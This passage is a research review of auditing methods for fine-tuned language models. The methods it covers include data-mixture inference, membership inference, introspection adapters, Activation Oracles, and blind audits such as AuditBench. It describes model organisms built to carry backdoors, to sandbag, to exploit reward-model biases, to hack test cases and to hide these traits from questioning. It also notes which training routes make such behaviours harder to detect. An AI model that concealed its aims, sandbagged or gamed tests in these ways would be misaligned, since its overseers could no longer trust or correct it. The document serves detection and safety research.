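These averages have to be turned into proportions. The simpler version averages over the checkpoints and applies a softmax with temperature τ. The proportions depend heavily on τ. For two domains with averages of 0.6 and 0.4, a τ of 0.1 gives shares of 88% and 12%, while a τ of 0.5 gives 60% and 40%. The other version avoids having to choose τ by fine-tuning many models on known mixtures and training a small network to predict the mixture from the scores.

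*WARP* tests both versions on BERT and GPT-2 Small, with 40 mixtures for each of four text datasets. The trained version learned from 32 mixtures at a time and predicted the other eight. The table gives the mean absolute error, so 0.10 means the estimated share of a domain was wrong by 10 percentage points on average. The simulated paths here are straight lines between the two models.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 Small |
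|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| Softmax, simulated path | 0.086 | 0.130 |
| Softmax, real checkpoints | 0.214 | 0.154 |
| Trained network, simulated path | 0.047 | 0.104 |
| Trained network, real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data. The baseline measures how much the loss on each example fell between the base and tuned models, counts a large fall as a sign of membership, and compares the number of apparent members across domains. The trained network had a lower average error, but membership inference did better on four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. It also beat the softmax version on BERT, which contradicts the paper's text.

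The GPT-2 errors are fairly large for practical use, since a true share of 40% could easily be estimated as 30% or 50%. The "domains" were also classes within one dataset, such as the star ratings of Yelp reviews, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would separate web pages from code or scientific papers.

Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) present a stronger membership test in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*. They give a model the start of a text and use reinforcement learning to reward it for reproducing the rest, on the theory that this is easier if the model was trained on the text. They measure success by AUC, the chance that a training text scores higher than one not used in training. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On competition mathematics problems that they had added to a 7-billion-parameter model's training data, the method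 reached 0.859, compared with 0.783 for the best test without extra training.

On Tulu 3's public fine-tuning data, subtracting a matching base model's loss from Tulu 3's did just as well as reconstruction and took much less compute. It gave AUCs of 0.680 and 0.662 on two parts of the data, compared with 0.665 and 0.656 for reconstruction. These AUCs are too low to settle whether any single text was in the data.

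### Why simulated checkpoints beat real ones

Invented checkpoints reveal more than those the model passed through, which *WARP* attributes to smoothness. Real training uses small random batches and a changing learning rate, so the scores vary from one checkpoint to the next for reasons unrelated to the mixture.

The formula for a straight path supports this. The difference between the tuned model and a simulated checkpoint is

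θ_f − θ(α) = (1 − α)(θ_f − θ₀)

so *v* has the same direction at all 15 points, and only the gradients change. On the real path the direction changes too. Near the end of training, the remaining difference is small and may consist largely of noise from the last few batches. A network that learns from only 32 examples would probably struggle to separate that noise from the effect of the mixture.

Simulating a path is not enough on its own, because curved paths made by spherical interpolation did much worse than straight ones. With the trained network, the curved paths had errors of 0.130 on BERT and 0.172 on GPT-2, and the GPT-2 result was worse than guessing equal shares. Real checkpoints also beat the straight path in one case, the softmax version for GPT-2 on AG News (0.152 against 0.185). Averaging neighbouring real checkpoints should remove much of the noise, so it would be a useful test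 of the smoothness explanation.

### What the methods assume

Both methods need the base model and the loss, because without them an auditor can't compute the gradients or the weight change. SELECT seems to work even when the auditor guesses the optimiser wrong. Morris and colleagues varied the optimisers used for the original and retrained Llama 1B models, and perplexity with SELECT ranged from 1.97 to 2.73, compared with 3.39 to 3.75 for random texts.

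A model trained in several stages, such as supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, would be harder to handle, because the checkpoint between the stages might be far from the straight line between the base and final models. Neither method has been tested on such a model.

*WARP* also makes the strong assumption that the list of domains covers the training data. If an auditor of R1 1776 listed only mathematics, code and cooking, *WARP* would still return three shares adding up to 100%, although none of them concerns Chinese politics. SELECT has no such list, but it can only return texts from its pool.

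Both methods have been tried only on small models, up to 3 billion parameters for SELECT and far fewer for *WARP*, and on at most 10,000 fine-tuning examples. Work on larger models has mostly used their output. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates the proportions of different kinds of text in the pretraining data of models of up to 65 billion parameters by generating text from neutral prompts, sorting it with a classifier, and correcting for the classifier's known errors. For example, if the classifier labels 90% of web text and 20% of code as web text, and it labels 69% of a model's output as web text, the corrected share of web text is 70%, because 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69.

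The estimated and true proportions overlapped by 79% to 95% with six broad domains, 62% to 66% with 17 domains, and 30% with 87 programming languages. Web text dominates most of these mixtures, which makes even the high figures less impressive. For OLMo 3, which Luo and colleagues held back as a test, the overlap was 86.4%, slightly below the 87.6% they would have got by assuming the same proportions as the first OLMo model. They also warn that preference training and instruction tuning may distort the estimates, which makes the method less suitable for most released assistants.

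### Data used in reinforcement learning

Training data is harder to recover after reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own replies and the auditor has no fixed text whose loss should have fallen. An auditor who guessed the reward could score the model's replies to each candidate prompt and compute the prompt's gradient from them, but neither SELECT nor *WARP* does this.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, show that ordinary membership inference can fail on models trained by reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2-7B on 64 mathematics problems, either by imitating the reference solutions or by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. A membership test based on the model's loss on the reference solutions reached an AUC of 0.908 after two epochs of imitation, but only 0.494, about chance, after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement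 learning changed the loss by almost the same amount for problems the model had trained on and problems it hadn't.

The training still affected the model's answers. Its accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the training problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the others. With only 64 problems in each group, the size of this difference is very uncertain, but it suggests examining how the model responds to a prompt instead of the probability it assigns to a given solution.

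In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) infer whether a prompt was used in reinforcement learning by comparing the tuned model with its checkpoint from just before that training. For each prompt, they measure how often each model answers correctly and how far the models' token probabilities differ on the tuned model's replies. A classifier trained on prompts with known membership combines these measurements. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.84 for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

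The method worked best on prompts where the model's success rate had changed or was still mixed, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.94. It performed close to chance on prompts that the base model already solved every time, because when every sampled answer gets the same reward, GRPO treats none as better than average and the prompt contributes little to training. An auditor must also be able to check the answers, which requires knowing roughly what the developer rewarded.

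Many developers don't release the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) look for training prompts without it. They sample many answers to each prompt and measure how similar the closest ones are, because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, especially on prompts it trained on. The average AUC across eight models was 0.70, with scores of 0.72 and 0.76 for two released models with 32 billion parameters.

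For the released models, however, the unseen problems came from different sources, including recent competitions. Harder problems might produce more varied answers whether or not the model had trained on them. If the base model is available, running the same test on it would show how much of the difference existed before reinforcement learning.

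## Training models to describe their own fine-tuning

An auditor who has a list of tokens or a set of similar texts still has to work out what a model learned. Since 2025, several groups have tried training fine-tuned models to describe in plain English how fine-tuning changed them.

Researchers make many fine-tunes of one base model, each with a behaviour they chose and can therefore describe. They train a reader on these pairs of models and descriptions, then apply it to a fine-tune it was not trained on. The reader is usually a LoRA adapter added on top of the fine-tune's weight changes, so the fine-tuned model answers questions about itself. In an example from Anthropic, one fine-tune acts as a deceptive car mechanic. When someone asks whether it has any unsafe behaviours, the adapter should make it reply that it downplays car safety problems.

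### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their version Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). Let *M*ᵢ be one of *n* fine-tunes, *q* a question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and *y*ᵢ the correct answer for that model. Training changes only the adapter *A*, and minimises

*L*(*A*) = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ Σₜ log *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ,ₜ | *q*, *y*ᵢ,₁ … *y*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

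where *p*ᵢ gives the token probabilities of *M*ᵢ with *A* added. This is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, averaged over models instead of prompts. Because the question is always the same, an adapter that ignored the fine-tunes would give the same answer for all of them. With two fine-tunes, one about basketball and one about cheese, it could do no better than give each one-word answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. To get a lower loss, the answer has to depend on how the two models differ.

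Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which trains a model to mention a particular topic only after a trigger. One makes the model refer to American basketball only when the user's message begins with a "SEP code" starting with 432. They trained DIT on 4,660 of these adapters and tested it on the other 100, which had different topics.

A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. With Qwen3-4B, DIT averaged 4.76. Without DIT, the fine-tuned models' answers to the same question scored 1.21, and another model's guesses based on their replies to 20 questions scored 1.38. These baselines were unlikely to succeed because the questions did not include the trigger. When the researchers added it, the 20-question method did about as well as DIT, so DIT is roughly as useful as knowing the trigger. DIT still scored at least 4.58 on models whose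 trigger was an invisible character, which was absent from its training data.

In a second test, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 100 made-up news stories that expanded on one headline, and a new DIT adapter had to recover the headline. They then applied each adapter to the other kind of fine-tuned model.

| Reader | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
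| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Both tasks amount to naming what the training text was about, yet each adapter barely worked on the other's task. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small size and narrow range of the training set. Answer format does not explain it, because another model converted the answers to the right format before scoring.

DIT also failed when the researchers trained it to report the triggers, with no correct answers in 100 attempts on any of five models. They suggest that reporting a topic only requires the model to produce something like the hidden behaviour, whereas reporting a trigger requires it to work backwards from a circuit that recognises the trigger. An auditor using DIT might therefore learn that a model has a hidden interest in basketball but not what triggers it.

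### Introspection Adapters

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used larger models, mostly Llama 3.3 70B, and much more varied fine-tunes, drawn from eight categories of behaviour.

| Category | Fine-tunes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when fixing spelling |
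| Heuristics | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |
| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, often alongside harmless quirks |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers mathematics questions correctly only with a password |

They also tried to remove shortcuts from the fine-tuning data. For the rare quirks, for example, they deleted replies that explicitly mentioned the behaviour, so that a fine-tuned model could not repeat a description it had learned to write.

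Supervised training raises the probability of correct descriptions but does not directly penalise plausible wrong ones. Shenoy and colleagues therefore added a DPO stage. They applied the adapter to fine-tuned models held out from the supervised stage, and a language model scored its reports from 1 to 10 for accuracy. Some preference pairs matched a report scoring at least 7 with one scoring at least two points lower. Others matched the true description with a description of an unrelated behaviour. DPO raised the rate of correct reports on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of model. The researchers hypothesise that this is because the reports contained fewer invented behaviours.

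Model size mattered most. On new behaviours from familiar categories, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size. Training on more categories of behaviour also helped, but less with unfamiliar models. Going from one category to seven raised the share of correct reports on familiar categories from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the benchmark of models that resist direct questioning, the share rose from 1.9% to only 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off.

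With the 70B model, an auditing agent that could use the adapter succeeded on AuditBench 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The scoring was generous for every tool, since the agent made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. The adapter also produced at least one correct report on 50 of the 56 models, but an auditor who didn't already know the answer would have to pick the correct report out of many wrong ones.

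With the adapter, a version of the model with 52 biases reported 16 of them, compared with 2 without it. This is slightly below the third or more that Diff Mining's tokens pointed to, but the adapter's reports state the biases explicitly. The model never mentioned trying to score well with reward models, the goal behind all 52. The adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model, and its training descriptions did not include a goal shared by many behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues also found that the adapter could often reveal that a model had been secretly fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

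False alarms are a serious problem. In a test on two models from an earlier auditing game, both trained to sandbag, 33.0% of the reports described some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of reports from AuditBench models that did not sandbag. If one model in ten were a sandbagger, a single report of sandbagging would be right only about 19% of the time. Many reports from the same model would be more informative, but the adapter never identified the specific behaviour of either model. The result is still notable because ten other methods had failed to detect these models reliably. This version of the adapter had trained on sandbaggers of another kind, however, so sandbagging was not entirely new to it.

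### Memorising the training models

A few hundred fine-tunes is a small training set. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained readers on 520 of Shenoy and colleagues' fine-tunes, using Qwen3-14B. By about step 300, after roughly 18 passes through the fine-tunes, the reader had largely memorised their descriptions. Its performance on AuditBench peaked around then and declined slightly afterwards.

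To get more training examples without more fine-tuning, Boëlle and colleagues average the weights of two existing fine-tunes:

θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Fine-tunes of the same base model can usually be averaged in this way, and the result behaves somewhat like both. If one fine-tune mentions tidal pools and the other adds spelling errors, the reader learns to report both habits for the average. When three-quarters of the training examples were averages, correct reports on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 15% to 20%.

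Randomly strengthening or weakening each fine-tune's weight changes also prevented the late decline, but did not raise the peak. This suggests that the averages add something more useful than variation in the size of the weight changes, but they can't add new kinds of behaviour. In the hardest part of AuditBench, where the models learned their behaviours from made-up documents and were then given preference training against confessing, the gain was only 0.36 points. Boëlle and colleagues also say that moving from supervised fine-tunes to models trained by reinforcement learning remains difficult.

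### Activation Oracles

An Activation Oracle needs no collection of labelled fine-tunes. It is a copy of the base model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and add an activation vector *v* from the model under study to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder:

*h*_new = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖

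The training questions are about the system prompt behind a conversation, whether a text has some property, and which words came just before or after the activations. All the training activations come from the base model. After training, an auditor can supply activations from a fine-tuned model, or the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations on the same text.

The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h* before adding it to *h*. If *h* is (3, 4), with length 5, then differences of (0, 0.2) and (0, 20) both give (3, 9). This lets one oracle accept vectors from many sources, but the oracle can't distinguish a large change from a tiny one, so an auditor should check the size of the difference separately.

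Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle activation differences for six models trained on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. An auditing agent using the oracle's answers scored about 2 out of 5 on average, which means it identified the subject of the training. The Activation Difference Lens did equally well but needed tuning for each model. On models that hide a secret word, the oracle found the word 21% of the time from activations alone, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals.

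The oracles often guess wrong without showing doubt. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) found that many answers were too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles confidently invented details when pressed for them. Many apparent successes also had a simpler explanation. Oracles train mostly on predicting nearby words, so they can reconstruct the text around an activation and paraphrase it. This is less of a problem when the secret appears nowhere in the text, as in the secret-word test.

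*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved the training, which made the oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Galke Poech, 2026) looked for a reliable measure of confidence for four oracles whose accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%. With enough labelled examples, a rescaled probability of the answer word worked about as well as a method that needed twenty generated answers.

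### Concept-specific blind spots

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles trained on a suspect model's own activations were worse at reading that model than oracles trained on other models. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five secret words without saying it, then trained a separate oracle on each version's activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the base model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret.

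The oracle still encoded the missing word, since a simple classifier could identify it from the oracle's activations far more often than chance. Undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers also made the word more likely to appear in the answer. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on a "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but find "moon".

A plausible explanation is that traces of "leaf" were present throughout that oracle's training, whatever the correct answer was, so it learned to ignore them. Shenoy and colleagues found something similar with their adapters. For two AuditBench behaviours, reports were correct 22% and 26% of the time when the behaviour was new to the model, but 8% and 10% of the time when every fine-tune used to train the adapter already had it. Oracles and adapters may therefore be worst at reporting what was already in the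 starting model. The experiments with secret words cover only one base model and five words, but they suggest that it is better to train an oracle on the earliest available ancestor of a suspect model.

### Introspection or pattern recognition

Researchers often call these reports introspection. Shenoy and colleagues discuss a strict sense of the term, in which a model has access to facts about itself that it could not derive from its training data alone. They do not claim that their adapters achieve this. The adapters may instead have learned which traces of fine-tuning usually go with which descriptions.

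Some of the evidence suggests that the fine-tuned models already contain most of the information needed to describe their fine-tuning. On Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. A rank-1 adapter at one layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. Because the vector is the same for every fine-tuned model, it can't store a separate answer for each one. The information must come from the fine-tuned model, and the vector probably just makes the model more likely to report it.

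That information could be shallow, though. A model could name its fine-tuning topic just from the general rise in related words that Diff Mining detects, which would be useful to an auditor but would hardly count as self-knowledge. Goel and colleagues leave open whether DIT mainly reads weights or activations.

The model that gives the description can also be separate from the one it describes. *LoRAcles* (2026) trains a language model to take adapter weights as input and answer questions about them. It used up to 100,000 adapters, each trained on a few ordinary documents, and achieved the best results so far on AuditBench. It had some success at describing triggers defined by meaning, but it often invents behaviours and finds only the most prominent changes. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) had a language model read the weights of tiny networks with about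 2,000 parameters, without a base model for comparison. The language model could detect backdoors after training only on harmless anomalies, but did worse when a backdoor used a different route through the network. Kabra and colleagues conclude that it recognises statistical signs of a backdoor rather than the mechanism.

If the reports come from genuine self-knowledge, an adapter should still work when the training method is unfamiliar, because the model would know its behaviour however it had acquired it. If the adapter only recognises patterns, it should work only when a new fine-tune leaves familiar traces, and should otherwise tend to report something from its own training set. Shenoy and colleagues observed this kind of error when their adapters tended to report the training behaviours on models that had none of them. The reports also depended on which models the adapters were trained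 on. Including benign roleplay lowered correct reports on one group of harmful models from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it biased the adapter towards reporting harmless behaviour. But the adapters did generalise to AuditBench models trained by quite different methods, which would be surprising if they had only memorised traces of their own training set.

The most realistic test comes from Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 adapters that other people had published, often for purposes unrelated to safety, and measured whether each made its base model more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. The readers had to identify whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, such as fraud. The table shows the readers' accuracy for Qwen3-14B.

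| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest training answer | 64.6% | 43.7% | 48.4% |
| Simple classifier on activations | 66.4% | 64.8% | 45.0% |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6% | 62.1% | 47.0% |
| Adapter that receives the fine-tuning change separately | 72.6% | 66.9% | 56.3% |

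When both the model and the category were new, the standard adapter was no more accurate than always giving the same answer. It did better on a measure that gives the rarer answers equal weight, so it had learned something, but the simple classifier beat it on that measure too. The fourth method, designed by Yoshida and colleagues, separates the base model's output from the change fine-tuning made at each layer. Its advantage suggests that part of the difficulty is distinguishing the two.

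In all these projects, the training descriptions cover topics, texts or behaviours, and none names the reward or loss that produced a fine-tune. To test whether a reader can report the training objective, researchers would need fine-tunes that behave alike but come from different objectives. They could start with the Italian-food models that Szablewski and colleagues trained by seven methods. They could leave one method out of the reader's training, then check whether the reader labels that method as unfamiliar or as one of the methods it was trained on.

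## Audits of models with planted behaviours

In most experiments so far, researchers tested a method on behaviours they had planted themselves and knew how to recognise. A blind audit is a harder test, in which one team trains a model with a hidden behaviour and auditors who don't know what it is have limited time to find it. Success depends on the tools and on how the auditors choose them and interpret the results.

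### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues asked four human teams to investigate a language model with a hidden objective. The model exploited 52 supposed biases in reward models and concealed that it was doing so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks and colleagues trained it. The model first learned to predict made-up documents about the supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught it to act on the biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to resist attempts to make it reveal its objective.

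Marks and colleagues left five biases out of the reward training, so the model had read about them but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. A model that exploits them anyway has learned something broader than the rewarded habits. Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning, and their version exploited the held-out biases. A version trained only to imitate high-reward replies generalised less well. Behaviour on held-out cases may therefore reveal something about the training method, although the data also differed, since DPO used low-reward replies too.

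*AuditBench* reports that three of the four teams in the auditing game found the hidden objective. Szablewski and colleagues describe teams finding it by inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder. The teams do not seem to have compared models. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) list access to the model from before fine-tuning as a difference between their audits and the game.

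The training data probably contributed much more. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and a tool that searched the training data by meaning were key to AI agents winning the same game. Marks and colleagues had trained their sparse autoencoder on the made-up documents, so the interpretability work drew on the training data too.

Searching the data was probably easier than it would be in a real audit, because the documents stated the answer. An auditor who noticed chocolate in the model's responses could search for it and find a text explaining that reward models give higher scores to responses that include chocolate. If a model had learned to exploit a real reward model by trial and error, its training data would probably contain no such explanation.

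A single agent won the game 13% of the time and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would produce at least one win 43% of the time, so the improvement may come mostly from more attempts. Anthropic also used the game while developing the agents, which may have inflated both figures.

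Sheshadri and colleagues tried simpler methods on their replication, having the model write the user's next message or complete a third-person passage about "the assistant". With the original model, Marks and colleagues had found information about the biases in 1.2% of the user messages and 11.4% of the third-person passages. Sheshadri and colleagues found almost none with either method. But they took only 100 samples of each kind, and a true rate of 1.2% would produce no successes about 30% of the time, so only the third-person result clearly differs from the original.

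They had more success with an autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model. One of its features was active both when the replication exploited several unrelated biases and on the documents describing those biases. In ordinary Llama, the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including text about machine learning. This suggests that fine-tuning gave an existing feature a new use. But Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for and used the model's training prompts to find the feature, so they are unsure whether it would have helped a blind team.

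An auditor with the replication and its base model can get some of this information without the training data, since Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. The documents would still be more useful, because they explain what the biases have in common.

### AuditBench

One model is too few to show which auditing tools work in general. *AuditBench* contains 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

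Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 made-up documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. The researchers then trained every model not to confess. An automated interviewer drew out confessions, and another model rewrote the replies to remove them. The researchers trained some models to imitate the rewritten replies and the rest with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a preference method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. KTO also penalises the original confessions, and models trained with it confessed less often.

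An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
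| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply. With scaffolding, a helper model writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results at once.

The 58.0% average combines very different results for the two kinds of planting. Scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of document-trained models, which implies only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. This is probably because a model trained on documents tends to write similar documents when it continues raw text. The tool therefore works largely by recovering training data, and there is much less to recover when the data only demonstrate the behaviour.

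The interpretability tools were two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the Logit Lens and Activation Oracles. On document-trained models that had learned to imitate the rewritten replies, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the matching conversation-trained models, the average rose only from 33.5% to 34.4%. After KTO, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone. Most of the tools examine the target model by itself, so the results don't show how much an auditor would gain by comparing the target with the original Llama.

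### Why good evidence doesn't always help

A tool can produce useful evidence without making an agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap, and it arises partly because agents don't use the tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill replies, they often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

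A tool can also distract an agent from a better method. With Petri's reports, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without the reports, because it asked the model far fewer questions of its own. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

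Relevant evidence doesn't always lead the agent to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases the evidence was specific enough to help. On a document-trained model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the autoencoder, 14 with Activation Oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling.

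The gap may be smaller for more capable agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 is much less capable than the best models of late 2026, so these success rates probably understate what agents could now achieve with the same tools.

### The Model Organism Lottery

Behaviours in AuditBench vary in strength from model to model, so one model may be easier to audit because it shows its behaviour more often. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this by matching the strength of each behaviour across seven training methods. They built 61 models from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, with three planted behaviours: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines.

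Six of the methods fine-tune a finished model on conversations, documents or preference pairs, each with or without an equal amount of ordinary data. The seventh builds the behaviour into ordinary post-training. OLMo's training data are public, so the team could change some of the data and rerun the original DPO stage. For the Italian-food model, they rewrote some of the existing preference pairs. This method is closer to how a developer might introduce a preference by accident.

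The team also trained 96 "student" models, each to imitate the replies of a model with a planted behaviour. Each student had a different architecture from its teacher, because models with the same starting point can pass on traits through apparently unrelated data. The table shows how often an investigator who didn't know the behaviour could identify it from an Activation Oracle's answers. The oracles read activation differences on prompts unrelated to the behaviour.

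| Models | Identified |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, behaviour built into post-training | 10.8% |
| Students of conversation-trained models | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained models | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained models | 5.6% |

Building the behaviour into post-training made it much harder to find, although the models showed it about as often. These models also generally scored lowest or second lowest with steering. Results from the Logit Lens were less consistent, and it revealed the Italian-food preference fairly easily. One plausible reason for the drop is that the altered examples look like the rest of the preference data, so training does not push the model strongly towards a single subject.

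Szablewski and colleagues suggest something similar for the students. A student learns from its teacher's ordinary-looking replies and never sees the odd documents or conversations that produced the behaviour. The latest training stage may also reveal little about where a behaviour came from. An auditor who correctly inferred that the student of a DPO-trained model had learned by supervised imitation would still not know that its preference for Italian food came from its teacher's DPO training.

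Mixing ordinary data into the training had no consistent effect on the oracle's accuracy. In eight comparisons with OLMo models, accuracy fell sharply in two, rose sharply in two and stayed about the same in four. This seems to conflict with the finding that an equal share of ordinary text nearly erases the traces that the Activation Difference Lens detects. But the two studies used different tools and behaviours, and Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the behaviour equally strong, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, mixing in ordinary data is not a reliable way to hide a behaviour or to make a benchmark model realistic.

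Chance explains little of the variation. Retraining the cake models on the same data in two other orders hardly changed their scores. The source of the data mattered more. Submarine models trained on synthetic preference data were generally harder to interpret than those trained on data from elsewhere, even though they showed the habit about equally often. However, these models are all small and have harmless behaviours, so the percentages may not apply to large models with more complicated aims.

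### Ancestor and sibling comparisons

Activation Oracles and the Logit Lens can also read a model's activations directly, without subtracting those of a reference model. Szablewski and colleagues found that subtraction generally gave better results and also made them depend more on the training method. For the Italian-food models, oracles that read a difference did much better with some training methods than with others, while oracles that read a single model did about equally well with all of them.

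In the main experiments, the reference was an ancestor, the last checkpoint before any preference training. For the OLMo models, the difference therefore included the effects of both ordinary preference training and the planted behaviour. Subtracting a sibling with similar ordinary training instead should remove much of the effect of ordinary training. For example, if ordinary training changes the average activation by (3, 0) and the planted behaviour changes it by (0, 1), subtracting the ancestor gives (3, 1), which mostly reflects ordinary training. If ordinary training changed the sibling by (2.8, 0.1), subtracting the sibling gives (0.2, 0.9), which mostly reflects the planted behaviour.

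The team made the sibling by rerunning ordinary DPO with the data in a different order. The choice of reference often made little difference to oracles and steering, but the Logit Lens results differed widely. It is unclear why the sibling didn't help more consistently. An auditor who has both references should probably try both, and should be suspicious of a finding that appears with only one.

### Planting a behaviour with less damage

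Wang and colleagues examined whether damage from planting a behaviour affects an audit. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to multiple-choice medical questions, for example by recommending lower doses for Asian patients. The training data included matching questions without the relevant detail, so that the model would learn to show the bias only when that detail was present.

DPO preserved more of the model's medical ability than supervised fine-tuning did, and scaling down the weight changes preserved still more. For one model with an age bias, medical accuracy rose from 82% of the base model's to as much as 97% as the multiplier on the weight changes fell. The rate of biased answers stayed about the same at a multiplier of 0.8, but the bias became too weak at 0.6 and below. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the behaviour it causes.

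On unrelated text, almost none of the words decoded from these models' average activation differences related to the biases, even when no ordinary data was mixed into the training. Narrow fine-tuning thus doesn't always produce the traces that the Activation Difference Lens detects. This is probably because the models learned only which answer to choose, and the matching questions penalised them for applying the bias everywhere.

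An auditing agent then investigated 163 of these models. It started with ten answers that showed the bias, so its task was easier than a fully blind audit. It did best on race and worst on age. Interpretability tools helped with race, but steering lowered the average score for age by 0.21 on a five-point scale. How often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning was the best predictor of success from text alone, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

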